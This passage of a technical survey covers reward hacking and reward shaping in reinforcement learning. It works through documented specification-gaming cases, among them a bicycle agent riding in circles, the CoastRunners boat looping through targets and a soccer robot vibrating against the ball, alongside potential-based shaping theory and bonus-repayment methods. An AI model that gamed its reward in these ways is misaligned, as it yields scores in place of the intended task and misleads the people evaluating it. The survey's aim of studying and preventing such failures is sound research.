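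Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy and a true reward as hackable even if the only problem is a policy with low proxy reward and very high true reward that training would never find, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, the best one for the learned reward and a reference policy. The definition then tests whether training on the proxy makes the agent worse than the reference, which is much closer to what a designer needs to know.

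### A bicycle that rides in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. To speed up learning, they rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the agent rode in small circles and could collect reward without limit.

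A made-up example shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away, the circle is 20 metres across, and each metre of approach earns one point. Each lap takes the bicycle about 20 metres closer and then back, earning about 20 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points once. The circling agent earns as much after 50 laps and can keep going. If the agent lost one point for each metre of retreat, every lap would add up to zero.

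Discounting weakens the incentive without necessarily removing it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) works through a similar case on a grid, where an agent steps back and forth between two neighbouring cells. With turns, a full cycle takes six actions and earns a bonus of about 0.118. At $\gamma = 0.99$, repeating the cycle forever is worth

$$\frac{0.118}{1 - 0.99^6} \approx 2.0,$$

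which is of the same order as the discounted return for reaching the goal. This is a calculation about what the reward favours, so it doesn't show how often a trained agent would learn the cycle.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* also mentions a soccer robot that received a reward for touching the ball. It learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it over and over. In both cases, the designers rewarded something that an agent does on the way to success, but the agent received the reward whether or not it went on to succeed.

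### Resting at a halfway point

An agent can also do this without moving. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct a task with three states:

- The *common state* has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step.
- The *instrumental goal* comes next and has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
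- The *terminal goal* has a large reward $M$. The agent then returns to the common state.

The best policy always moves on. With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/100$, a cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. The agent earns $20 - 1 = 19$ per cycle, or about 0.19 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Suppose a designer, to encourage the agent, raises the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to 1, a twentieth of $M$. Staying there now earns 1 per step, while the full cycle earns $21/102$, or about 0.21, per step. The best policy for this training reward is therefore the worst for the task. Any reward above about 0.2 at the instrumental goal has this effect.

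Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as mixing up reward and value. Let $V_*(s)$ be the value of state $s$, meaning how much more reward than average the agent can expect from there on if it acts well. A training reward $\hat r$ conflates the two if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some $\beta$ above 0. They prove that for any fixed lower limit on $\beta$, however small, optimising $\hat r$ leads to the worst average reward once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. They expect similar problems in larger environments that combine two features. States with high reward are hard to revisit, and states with low reward but high value are easy to stay in.

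Many sparse tasks probably have both features. An agent often has to start again after each success, but it can stay near the goal indefinitely. With the cabinet reward, an arm receives reward for subgoals at every step, so it could in principle collect reward by holding the drawer slightly open. If the episode doesn't end on success, the arm has little incentive to do this, because the reward per step is higher with the drawer fully open.

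The same problem can arise without anyone writing the halfway reward by hand. Marklund and colleagues also consider a program that learns a reward from someone's choices. A person who dislikes vegetables may choose them for her health, and the program may conclude that she enjoys them. If people judge each option by everything they expect to follow from it, but the program assumes they judge only the immediate reward, the learned reward can equal the value function plus a constant. In the three-state task, an agent trained on that reward would stay at the instrumental goal.

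### A boat that never finishes the race

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a player earns points by hitting targets along the course but isn't directly rewarded for moving along it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

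Krakovna and colleagues present the targets as a badly designed shaping reward, which would make this case like the bicycle one. But according to OpenAI, the researchers used the game's score unchanged and assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. If so, the training reward was the same as the task reward, and the task reward didn't match the intended objective.

How well the agent performs depends on what counts as the task. The boat's final performance is excellent if the game score is the task reward, but the agent fails completely if the task is to finish the race. In that case, the points for hitting targets are a heuristic reward written by the game's makers. If a researcher removed every other added reward and trained the agent on the score alone, the boat would still circle.

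### How the gap grows with optimisation

Designers choose a reward partly because it works for the behaviour they have in mind, and agents like the boat exploit other behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this into its definition of reward hacking, which starts from a base policy representing ordinary behaviour. A reward counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimises the proxy and gets a lower true reward than the base policy did.

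In their traffic simulation, for example, a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers and are meant to reduce the total commuting time. Average speed is a reasonable proxy, because commutes are shorter when human drivers are moving faster. The definition also excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the negative of the true reward. An agent trained on that reward would do badly, but its correlation with the true reward would be negative from the start.

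An invented example shows how a strong correlation can fail. An agent can behave in three ways, and the table lists how often the base policy does each.

| Behaviour | Share under the base policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Does the task | 49.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Exploits a loophole | 0.1% | 3 | −5 |

The correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy is 0.88, so the proxy would look trustworthy in a sample of ordinary behaviour. Suppose an optimiser draws several behaviours at random from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The more behaviours it draws, the more strongly it optimises the proxy.

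| Candidates | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.19 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 2.26 | −2.79 |

Optimising the proxy nearly doubles the true reward with ten candidates, but with 100 the agent is already worse than the base policy, although the proxy is still rising. A single agent might also change quite suddenly, because it doesn't benefit from the loophole until it finds one.

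Experiments have produced curves of this shape. In *Reward hacking*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2025) list four environments with flawed rewards from their 2022 study: traffic control, the response to COVID, blood glucose monitoring and the Atari game Riverraid. According to Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues wrote the flawed rewards by hand and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some training runs, the proxy and the true reward first rose together, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A flawed reward doesn't always do harm, though, since the other four settings showed no reward hacking.

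Laidlaw and colleagues found the same breakdown in traffic control, pandemic mitigation, blood glucose regulation and the training of a language model on human feedback. In each, the proxy and the true reward were correlated under the base policy. After optimisation, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below the base policy's.

They also tested a remedy, a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The usual penalty compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action. Theirs compares occupancy measures, the shares of time that each policy spends in every combination of state and action, using the $\chi^2$ divergence:

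$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1.$$

Dividing by $\mu_{\text{base}}$ makes the penalty very large when a policy often does what the base policy rarely does. In the invented example, always doing the task has a divergence of about 1, and always exploiting the loophole has a divergence of 999. With the more common KL divergence, they are about 0.7 and 6.9. Laidlaw and colleagues report that their penalty led to better true reward in all the environments they tested, and that it was often less sensitive to its weight than a KL penalty. But their penalty requires a base policy that already behaves acceptably, which a designer facing a new sparse-reward task may not have.

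These experiments used proxies that were hand-written or learned from people's judgements, not novelty bonuses, so the results are more relevant to heuristic rewards than to intrinsic ones.

### Comparing the risks of the two kinds

The next table compares the two kinds of reward on four points and notes what supports each comparison.

| | Heuristic reward | Intrinsic reward | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
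| What it stands for | A person's idea of progress | How unfamiliar something is to the agent | Follows from the definitions |
| Whether the incentive lasts | Until someone changes or removes it | Usually fades, except with lasting noise | Calculation, and noisy-TV experiments |
| Effect of a stronger optimiser | Finds loopholes, but also escapes traps | Depends on where the novelty comes from | Some experiments for heuristic rewards, inference for intrinsic ones |
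| How visible the failure is | Behaviour can look competent | Task reward usually stays low | Inference from individual cases |

Heuristic rewards are more likely than intrinsic rewards to be mistaken for the task itself. Booth, Knox and colleagues observed in 2023 that designers often replace a sparse measure of success with a dense reward, and that experts typically find this reward by trial and error. Trial and error probably removes the loopholes that the current agent finds, but it doesn't protect against those that only a later agent would find. A reward may also work well in one set of trials partly because of the algorithm used in them.

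By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, an intrinsic reward is a proxy for the task only where unfamiliar situations and task reward tend to occur together. The agent that learned Pong from curiosity alone seems to be such a case, because curiosity was a useful guide to the score until the agent began seeking more bounces of the ball.

The strongest reason to consider intrinsic rewards safer is that many of them fade. The bicycle agent earns as much heuristic reward on its thousandth lap as on its first. With a count bonus instead, each lap would earn less than the one before, and the task reward would eventually matter more, even if no one noticed the problem. A designer can make a heuristic reward fade too, but has to choose when, and the schedule applies everywhere at once, whereas a count bonus fades first in the places the agent has visited most.

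This advantage depends on the type of bonus, because lasting noise or a count that restarts in each episode can keep a bonus from fading. Even a bonus that fades may still be present when training ends.

Fading can also leave the largest bonuses in dangerous places. Suppose an agent has visited each ordinary state 10,000 times but has reached the edge of a cliff only 100 times, because it usually falls off earlier and ends the episode. With a count bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, the bonus at the edge is ten times as large as in an ordinary state. Whether this justifies the risk depends on the bonus's weight and how harmful a fall is, but a count bonus rewards a new way to fall as much as a new room. A heuristic penalty can keep the agent away from the edge from the start. Falls in a simulator may only waste time, but a single fall can do damage to a physical robot that remains after the bonus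 has gone.

The claim that intrinsic rewards are safer than heuristic ones is most convincing when failures are harmless, the number of distinct situations is limited, and training continues long enough for the bonus to become small. This is an inference from how the bonuses work. Testing it would require training agents with each kind of reward on the same task and comparing how often they exploit the added reward.

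Krakovna and colleagues argue that mistakes in a reward matter more as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. They offer examples, not measurements. Skalse and colleagues mention one from Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, where an agent discovered a cartwheeling movement that beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. The collapses in true reward that Pan and colleagues observed also fit the argument.

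But the argument applies to rewards whose best policy is wrong. The distance reward in Trott and colleagues' mazes had the right best policy, so a stronger optimiser, meaning one that explores more widely, would be more likely to escape the local optimum, much as DQN did in the bit-flipping task. A designer who sees a heuristic reward fail therefore needs to know whether its best policy is wrong or the agent is stuck in a local optimum before switching to a stronger algorithm.

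A stronger agent could be either less or more distracted from the task by an intrinsic reward. An agent that learns to predict its surroundings faster would use up a curiosity reward sooner and return to the task. But if the surprise comes from real randomness, better prediction doesn't help, and an agent that plans well could become more efficient at finding the source and staying near it. The noisy-TV experiments provide no evidence for either effect, because they compared different rewards and didn't vary the strength of the optimiser.

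Some failures are easy to notice if the designer records the task reward separately. An agent stuck in front of a noisy TV collects little of it, and the circling bicycle never reaches the goal. Partial failures are harder to detect. The robot with the human-like gait scores well and looks right, and the state-count agents in FourRooms came close to the baseline. To tell whether such an agent falls short, the designer needs to compare it with a second agent, trained without the added reward or with a different one.

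OpenAI's researchers could tell from the boat's behaviour that something was wrong. Comparing task rewards would not have revealed the problem, because the boat had the highest score and an agent that finished the race would have scored lower.

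## Can an added reward leave the best policy unchanged?

An added reward can't change which policy is best if every policy collects the same total of it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to write a reward with this property for any environment. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives the discounted change in that number at every step:

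$$f(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

$\Phi$ can be any bounded function, such as minus the distance to the goal. By the theorem, the best policies with this reward are exactly the best policies without it, a property called policy invariance. This holds for any weight $\lambda$, because $\lambda\Phi$ is also a potential function.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further knowledge of the environment, the only changes to the rewards for transitions that are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged are adding a potential-based reward and multiplying the whole task reward by a positive number. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that don't have the potential-based form.

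### Why the additions cancel

Suppose an agent passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, s_3$. Its first three additions, with discounting, are

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big).$$

The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$. Only $\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains. After $T$ steps the same cancellation, called telescoping, gives

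$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Because $\Phi$ is bounded and $\gamma$ is less than 1, the first term shrinks to zero in an endless run, leaving a total of $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so no policy can change this total.

Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, which preserves the gaps between policies and their order. The added reward also preserves the gaps between actions in a given state. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best return the agent can get after taking action $a$ in state $s$, the added reward changes it to $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, and $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action.

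The bicycle agent could gain reward by riding in circles because it was rewarded for progress and not penalised for retreat. A loop of three states shows how a potential changes this. Let $\Phi$ be 1 at A, 2 at B and 3 at C, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Step | Payment for progress only | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 |
| C to A | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 3 = −2.1 |
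| One lap, discounted | 1.9 | −0.27 |
| Endless laps, discounted | 7.0 | −1 |

The agent still receives positive rewards on the way up to C, but the penalty for stepping back to A outweighs them. The added rewards total −1, which is $-\Phi(A)$, over endless laps or any other endless run from A.

A potential-based reward can be positive at every step without favouring any policy in the long run. Suppose $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the goal in metres and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that stands still 10 metres away receives $0.9 \times (-10) + 10 = 1$ at each step, for a discounted total of 10 over an endless run. An agent that starts there, goes straight to the goal and stays also collects a discounted total of 10, but sooner, so the two differ only in their task reward.

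### When an episode ends

If an episode stops after $N$ steps, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ has not shrunk to zero, and the agent's actions influence where the episode ends. Suppose the agent can step either to a goal, with a task reward of 1, or to a dead end, with a task reward of 0, and either step ends the episode. Suppose also that $\Phi$ is badly chosen, with values of 0 at the start, 1 at the goal and 3 at the dead end. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ for the goal and $0 + 2.7 = 2.7$ for the dead end, so the best policy now goes to the dead end instead of the goal.

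*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) summarises a remedy that Marek Grześ published in 2017. The potential is set to zero when an episode ends, whichever state the agent is in. In the example, both final steps then have an added reward of 0, so the goal is worth 1 and the dead end 0. The designer's bad guess no longer affects which policy is best.

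A neural network that learns the potential during training will not necessarily output zero at the end of an episode. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore points out that the designer has to set the potential to zero there explicitly.

### The potential as a starting guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gave another way to understand the theorem. Suppose one Q-learning agent starts with zeros in its table of estimated returns and trains on the task reward plus a potential-based reward. Another trains on the task reward alone, but starts with $\Phi(s)$ as its estimate for every action in state $s$. If both have the same experiences, they make the same updates.

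One step is enough to see why. Q-learning changes each estimate in proportion to an error, the difference between what the agent now expects and what it expected before. For the first agent, the error is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

The second agent's estimates are higher by $\Phi$, so its error is

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big) - \big(Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big).$$

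These are the same expression in a different order, so the two tables still differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$. That difference is the same for every action in a state, so an agent behaves identically with either table if it always picks the action with the highest estimate, or if it does so most of the time and otherwise acts at random.

A potential is thus an initial estimate of how good each state is, which the agent can revise with experience. The ideal estimate is the optimal value $V^*(s)$, which Ng and colleagues suggest using as the potential where the designer knows it. The expected shaped reward, $r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, is then zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so an agent could act optimally by looking one step ahead.

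Poor initial value estimates take time to correct. In the walled mazes, a potential equal to minus the straight-line distance to the goal would start the agent with high value estimates for the squares beside the wall. The theorem guarantees that going around the wall is still best, but the agent has to learn this. Bahrpeyma also warns against assuming that Wiewiora's equivalence holds for neural networks, where changing one estimate affects many others.

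### Why ordinary intrinsic rewards fall outside the theorem

The theorem assumes a fixed $\Phi$, so that the added reward for a step depends only on the states $s$ and $s'$. It does not cover count bonuses, ICM or RND, because they also depend on the agent's history.

Devlin and Kudenko took a first step towards covering such rewards in 2012 by letting the potential change over time. If $\Phi_t$ is the potential at step $t$, the added reward becomes

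$$f_t = \gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t).$$

The sum still telescopes, because the potential added when the agent arrives in a state is the same number that is subtracted when it leaves. This depends on when each potential is computed. If a program used the newer potential for both terms, each step would leave a remainder of $\Phi_t(s_t) - \Phi_{t+1}(s_t)$. If the potential measures novelty and falls as the agent looks at something, that remainder is positive, so the agent would receive extra reward for watching things become familiar.

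This result covers a bonus that the agent gives back when it leaves a state, but not one that it keeps. Another extension, proposed by Harutyunyan and colleagues in 2015, turned out to be partly wrong. It converts arbitrary rewards into potential-based ones by letting the potential depend on actions too. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Behboudian and colleagues later proved that this preserves the best first action of an episode but not necessarily the ones after it. Their replacement, PIES, reduces the bonus's weight to zero during training.

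### Paying the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues' Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM) converts ordinary intrinsic rewards into potential-based ones. The agent collects its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when PBIM subtracts them all. To make up for discounting, PBIM first divides each earlier bonus by $\gamma$ once for every step since the agent received it.

Suppose an episode lasts three steps, the first two bonuses are 1 and 0.5, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The penalty on the last step is $1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9 = 1.79$. Discounted to the start of the episode, the penalty is $0.81 \times 1.79 = 1.45$ and the bonuses add up to $1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1.45$, so they cancel.

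Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) lets the designer choose when the agent pays. If $f_t$ is the original bonus, the converted one is

$$f'_t = f_t - \sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,m_{t,i}\,f_i,$$

where $m_{t,i}$ is the share of the bonus from step $i$ that the agent repays at step $t$. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and no repayment can come before the bonus itself. PBIM is the case in which every repayment falls on the last step.

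The proof compares the choices an agent has at step $t$. Each future bonus will be cancelled by a later subtraction. That leaves only the subtractions for earlier bonuses, which the agent can no longer change, so its next action has no effect on the total added reward. This requires that a bonus doesn't depend on later actions in the same episode. Counts, ICM and RND meet this condition, but most versions of empowerment don't. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* also proves that GRM can reproduce every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies.

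A perfect optimiser would ignore a bonus that a later penalty always cancels. The bonus helps only while the agent hasn't yet learned about the penalty, and a longer delay between the two makes the penalty harder to learn about. Any benefit therefore comes early in training, while the guarantee that the bonus won't change the final policy depends on the agent eventually learning about the penalty.

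*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* tested several delays in the 8 × 8 version of DoorKey, training with PPO for 10 million frames. The bonus was $\alpha/n(s)$, where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ in the current episode. "Centred" versions first subtract the running average of the bonus. The table's time column shows how many millions of frames passed before the episode length first fell to its final average. Fewer steps per episode are better.

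| Bonus | Time, $\alpha = 0.005$, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Steps | Time, $\alpha = 0.025$, $\gamma = 0.995$ | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 35.9 | never | 634.8 |
| Not repaid | 1.46 | 37.3 | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | 2.29 | 37.1 | never | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, centred | 1.67 | 36.4 | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.01 | 37.4 | 1.18 | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, centred | 1.85 | 36.8 | 1.19 | 38.0 |
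| Repaid after 1 step | 5.39 | 36.2 | 5.86 | 35.7 |
| Repaid after 1 step, centred | 8.71 | 36.9 | 1.67 | 37.5 |

The waiting rule from the earlier two-action example explains why the unpaid bonus did so much more harm in the right-hand columns. Next to the goal, waiting one more step reduces the discounted goal reward by $1 - \gamma$. In the first setting this loss is 0.01, which is more than the 0.0025 bonus for a second visit to the same square. In the other setting the loss is 0.005, which is less than the 0.00625 bonus for even a fourth visit. The agent therefore gains by delaying, and because the visit counts restart, it can do so in every episode.

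Subtracting each bonus 10 steps after it was given fixed this without losing speed. Other subtraction schedules with the same guarantee did much worse. When the bonuses were subtracted at the end of the episode, without centring, the agent ran out of time in nearly every episode of the harder setting. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* suggests that this happens because the agent receives small positive rewards until a large penalty on the last step, so it first learns that the places where episodes end are bad, including the goal. With centring, the agent did learn to reach the goal, but it took 51 steps, and the best policy takes at most about 36. Even after 10 million frames, it had not found the optimal policy that the theorem guarantees is unchanged.

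Repayment after one step has a different weakness. Neighbouring squares tend to have similar bonuses, so each bonus nearly cancels the charge for the one before. The remainder is slightly negative, and more negative in unfamiliar places. The paper has no general rule for choosing the delay. The spread in its results comes from 16 parallel processes rather than separately trained agents, so repeating the experiment could change some of these rankings.

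Another test examined whether an RND bonus would hinder a Q-learning agent on a task it could solve without one, walking along a cliff to a goal. Agents without a bonus, and agents that had the bonus subtracted one step later, consistently learned the shortest route of 13 steps. Agents that kept the RND bonus took about 4,000 episodes to reach similar rewards, compared with 500 for those without a bonus. The researchers had slowed RND's predictor to keep the bonus from fading, so the delay is weak evidence about RND with ordinary settings.

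The evidence for making bonuses sum to a fixed total is weaker in harder games. Bahrpeyma reports that on Montezuma's Revenge, corrections like PBIM did no better than exploring without a bonus. A later method from the same research group, ADOPS, kept the bonus's advantage in that game. It uses the agent's estimates of future task reward and future bonus to adjust the bonus only where it would otherwise make a worse action look better, and doesn't make the bonuses sum to a fixed total. Its guarantee of leaving the best policy unchanged assumes that the algorithm settles on stable policies during training.

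### Potentials over what the agent knows

Repayment at the end of each episode treats what the agent learned as worthless once the episode is over. Lidayan and colleagues object to this, since information about a maze is still useful in the next attempt. They instead define a potential $\phi(h_t)$ over the whole training history $h_t$, which carries over between episodes:

$$f_t = \gamma\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1}).$$

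The potential could be the number of different states the agent has visited since training began. Lidayan and colleagues prove two theorems about rewards based on such potentials, each for a different kind of training.

In meta-learning, an outer program trains an agent to learn well across a family of tasks. One theorem shows that a reward of this form never changes which learning strategy is best in that setting, and that no other form can guarantee this. Lidayan and colleagues tested it with two slot-machine arms, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%, and ten pulls per task. The potential was the number of pulls of whichever arm paid out first. With this potential, the outer program found the best strategy sooner. When that number was instead added directly as a reward, the program settled on agents that stuck with the first arm to pay out, even if it was the bad one. An agent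 that picks at random until its first win would get that win from the bad arm in one task out of ten.

The other theorem covers ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent looks for the best policy in a single task. The sum over an episode telescopes as before, but $\phi$ doesn't drop to zero at the end, so a policy can gain an artificial advantage by finishing with a high potential. Lidayan and colleagues show that this advantage eventually becomes negligible if the potential is bounded and never decreases during training.

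To see why, suppose the potential starts at 0, never falls and can't exceed 1. It can rise by 0.1 or more at most ten times. After the last such rise, no policy can gain as much as 0.1 from it, and the same argument works for any smaller number. Without an upper limit, the agent could go on being rewarded forever, for example for each new random picture on a screen. If the potential could fall, every episode would offer the same advantage for ending with it high. The theorem sets no limit on how much training it takes to reach the last large rise.

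A task with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10, illustrates the two conditions. One potential is the number of different levers tried so far, which cannot exceed 100. With this potential, DQN tried more levers at first and still learned to pull the rewarding lever every time. A bonus for variety in the last ten pulls has no such limit, and the agent trained with it kept switching between the rewarding lever and others.

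The Mountain Car experiment shows why the choice of potential matters even when all the options are safe. The car loses 1 point per step and has to back up one slope before it can climb the other. Lidayan and colleagues trained PPO with ten random seeds for each of these rewards:

- *Distance from the bottom of the valley, paid directly.* The car soon reached greater distances, but then learned to avoid the goal, because an episode that continues pays more.
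- *The same distance as an ordinary potential.* The best policy stayed the same, but the reward didn't help the car to learn. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that rolling back down cost it what it had just earned.
- *The greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed, as a potential over the history.* The car learned to reach the goal sooner and didn't avoid it.

A person chose the last reward from knowledge of the hill, as with a heuristic reward, but it fades with experience, as intrinsic rewards usually do. It suits this hill particularly well, so the experiment doesn't show that a designer could find an equally good potential for a more complicated task.

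Lidayan and colleagues describe how to convert curiosity rewards in a similar way. An ordinary potential, based on the errors of a fixed model, draws the agent towards unfamiliar states. A potential that depends on the agent's history rewards the best accuracy the agent's prediction model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. Watching a TV that shows random noise can't keep raising that accuracy, so the agent eventually stops earning reward for watching.

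### What the guarantee leaves open

Policy invariance describes what a perfect optimiser would learn, but real training may stop well short of that. In the DoorKey experiment, results for rewards with the same guarantee ranged from near-perfect routes to almost constant failure. Potential-based shaping also scored poorly on the robot tasks of Lee and colleagues. Bahrpeyma cites an experiment in which adding a constant to the potential made shaping more effective in deep reinforcement learning, although the constant makes no difference in theory. One possible reason is that the constant changes the reward for standing still. An agent standing still 10 metres from the goal receives 1 per step if $\Phi$ is minus the distance, but nothing if $\Phi$ is 10 minus the distance.

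A potential-based reward also preserves any faults in the task reward. If the boat in CoastRunners scores most by circling through the targets, circling remains the best policy, and the added reward may help the boat discover it sooner. For the same reason, a designer can't use a potential to express a new preference. The "bad style" rule in the cabinet task is meant to change how the arm behaves, so a version that left the best policies unchanged would defeat its purpose. A designer who values gentleness in itself should include it in the task reward.

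The guarantee can also fail because of how a training program handles rewards. DQN and SAC reuse old steps from a store called a replay buffer, and a changing potential will have changed by the time a step is reused. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating a stored step. If the program recalculates both terms with the current potential, each update uses a valid potential-based reward, though that reward keeps changing during training. If the program updates only the term for the state the agent reaches, the added rewards no longer cancel.

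Suppose the potentials of two states, A and B, were 1 and 2 when the agent stored its steps, and are now 2 and 4. Ignoring discounting, the added rewards for moving from A to B and back should sum to zero. But if each reward is the new potential of the state the agent enters minus the old potential of the state it leaves, the step to B earns $4 - 1 = 3$ and the step back earns $2 - 2 = 0$, so every round trip seems to earn 3.

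Bahrpeyma also lists reward normalisation among the parts of a training program that affect whether the guarantee holds. Dividing all rewards by a fixed number is harmless, but a divisor that changes during a run leaves terms that don't quite cancel. Clipping, which caps the size of each reward, can be worse. If the program clips rewards to between −1 and 1 in the loop from A to B to C, the reward of −2.1 for returning to A becomes −1, and a lap is worth $0.8 + 0.63 - 0.81 = 0.62$ instead of −0.27. The agent then gains reward by circling again, even though the potential is correct.

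### Should a limited agent train on the designer's reward?

Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg question whether preserving the best policy is the right aim. They separate the score by which a designer judges an agent from the reward on which the agent trains. For an agent $A$ and a range of possible environments $M$, the optimal reward is

$$\hat r^* = \arg\max_{\hat r}\;\mathbb{E}_M\big[\text{score of } A \text{ in } M \text{ when it trains on } \hat r\,\big].$$

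The designer's own score is one of the candidates for $\hat r$, so training on the optimal reward can't do worse than training on that score. It does strictly better when another reward can compensate for the agent's limits. A perfect learner would not need a different reward, but all real agents have limits. In Lidayan and colleagues' summary of the 2009 version of this argument, the best reward depends on what the environments have in common and on the properties of the learning agent.

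In the cliff-walking task, for example, reaching the goal earns 100 points, falling loses 100, and every other step loses 1. The shortest route runs along the edge and scores 88. But during training the agent took a random action at least 10% of the time, and one in four random actions moves it down, which on the edge means falling. By a rough calculation, an agent on this route would fall about a quarter of the time and average about 40 points. Walking one row further from the edge takes two more steps but would average about 80 with the same random actions. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* did find that agents with longer routes scored higher during training.

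A penalty for walking next to the cliff would therefore raise this agent's score by changing the best policy. A potential-based reward couldn't do the same, because Q-learning estimates the value of each action as if the agent will make no random moves afterwards, and walking along the edge is always best by that measure.

Some of an agent's limits can be addressed without a reward that changes the optimum. An agent that can look only one step ahead acts perfectly if its potential equals $V^*$, and an approximate potential may still help it a great deal. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, accounts for its own random moves when it estimates the value of actions, so it can learn to keep away from the edge using only the task reward. Finding the optimal reward, by contrast, requires training agents on many candidate rewards and comparing their scores, and the result suits only agents with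 the same limits.

Those limits may not last. Once the cliff-walking agent stops taking random actions, the cautious route scores 86 and the route along the edge scores 88. A penalty large enough to keep the agent away from the edge then lowers its score by 2 points in every episode. The loss is small here, but it appears only after the agent improves, when a designer who tuned the penalty on the earlier agent may no longer be checking.

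## Can training itself set how much the added reward counts?

As the cliff-walking penalty showed, an added reward that suits an agent early in training may not suit it later. A designer could adjust its weight by hand as the agent improves, but would have to repeat the work for every task. Several methods instead adjust the weight automatically during training. The simplest follow a fixed schedule, and the others set the weight based on the task reward that the agent collects.

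### Fading on a schedule

A schedule makes the weight depend only on how long training has lasted. In a linear schedule, the weight in training round $i$ is

$$\lambda(i) = \lambda_{\max} - (\lambda_{\max} - \lambda_{\min})\min\left(\frac{i}{I}, 1\right),$$

so it falls steadily for $I$ rounds and then stays at $\lambda_{\min}$. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero, the agent ends up training on the task reward alone.

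The right length for a schedule depends on the size of the added reward. In the earlier waiting example, the agent waits as long as the weighted heuristic reward is more than 1 per step. Suppose the heuristic reward is 1.2 and its weight falls from 1 to 0 over 1,000 rounds. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the weight reaches 0.83, after 167 rounds. If the heuristic reward were 12, waiting would be worthwhile until round 917, leaving only 83 rounds to learn the task. If the schedule is too short, however, the added reward may vanish before the agent has ever reached the goal.

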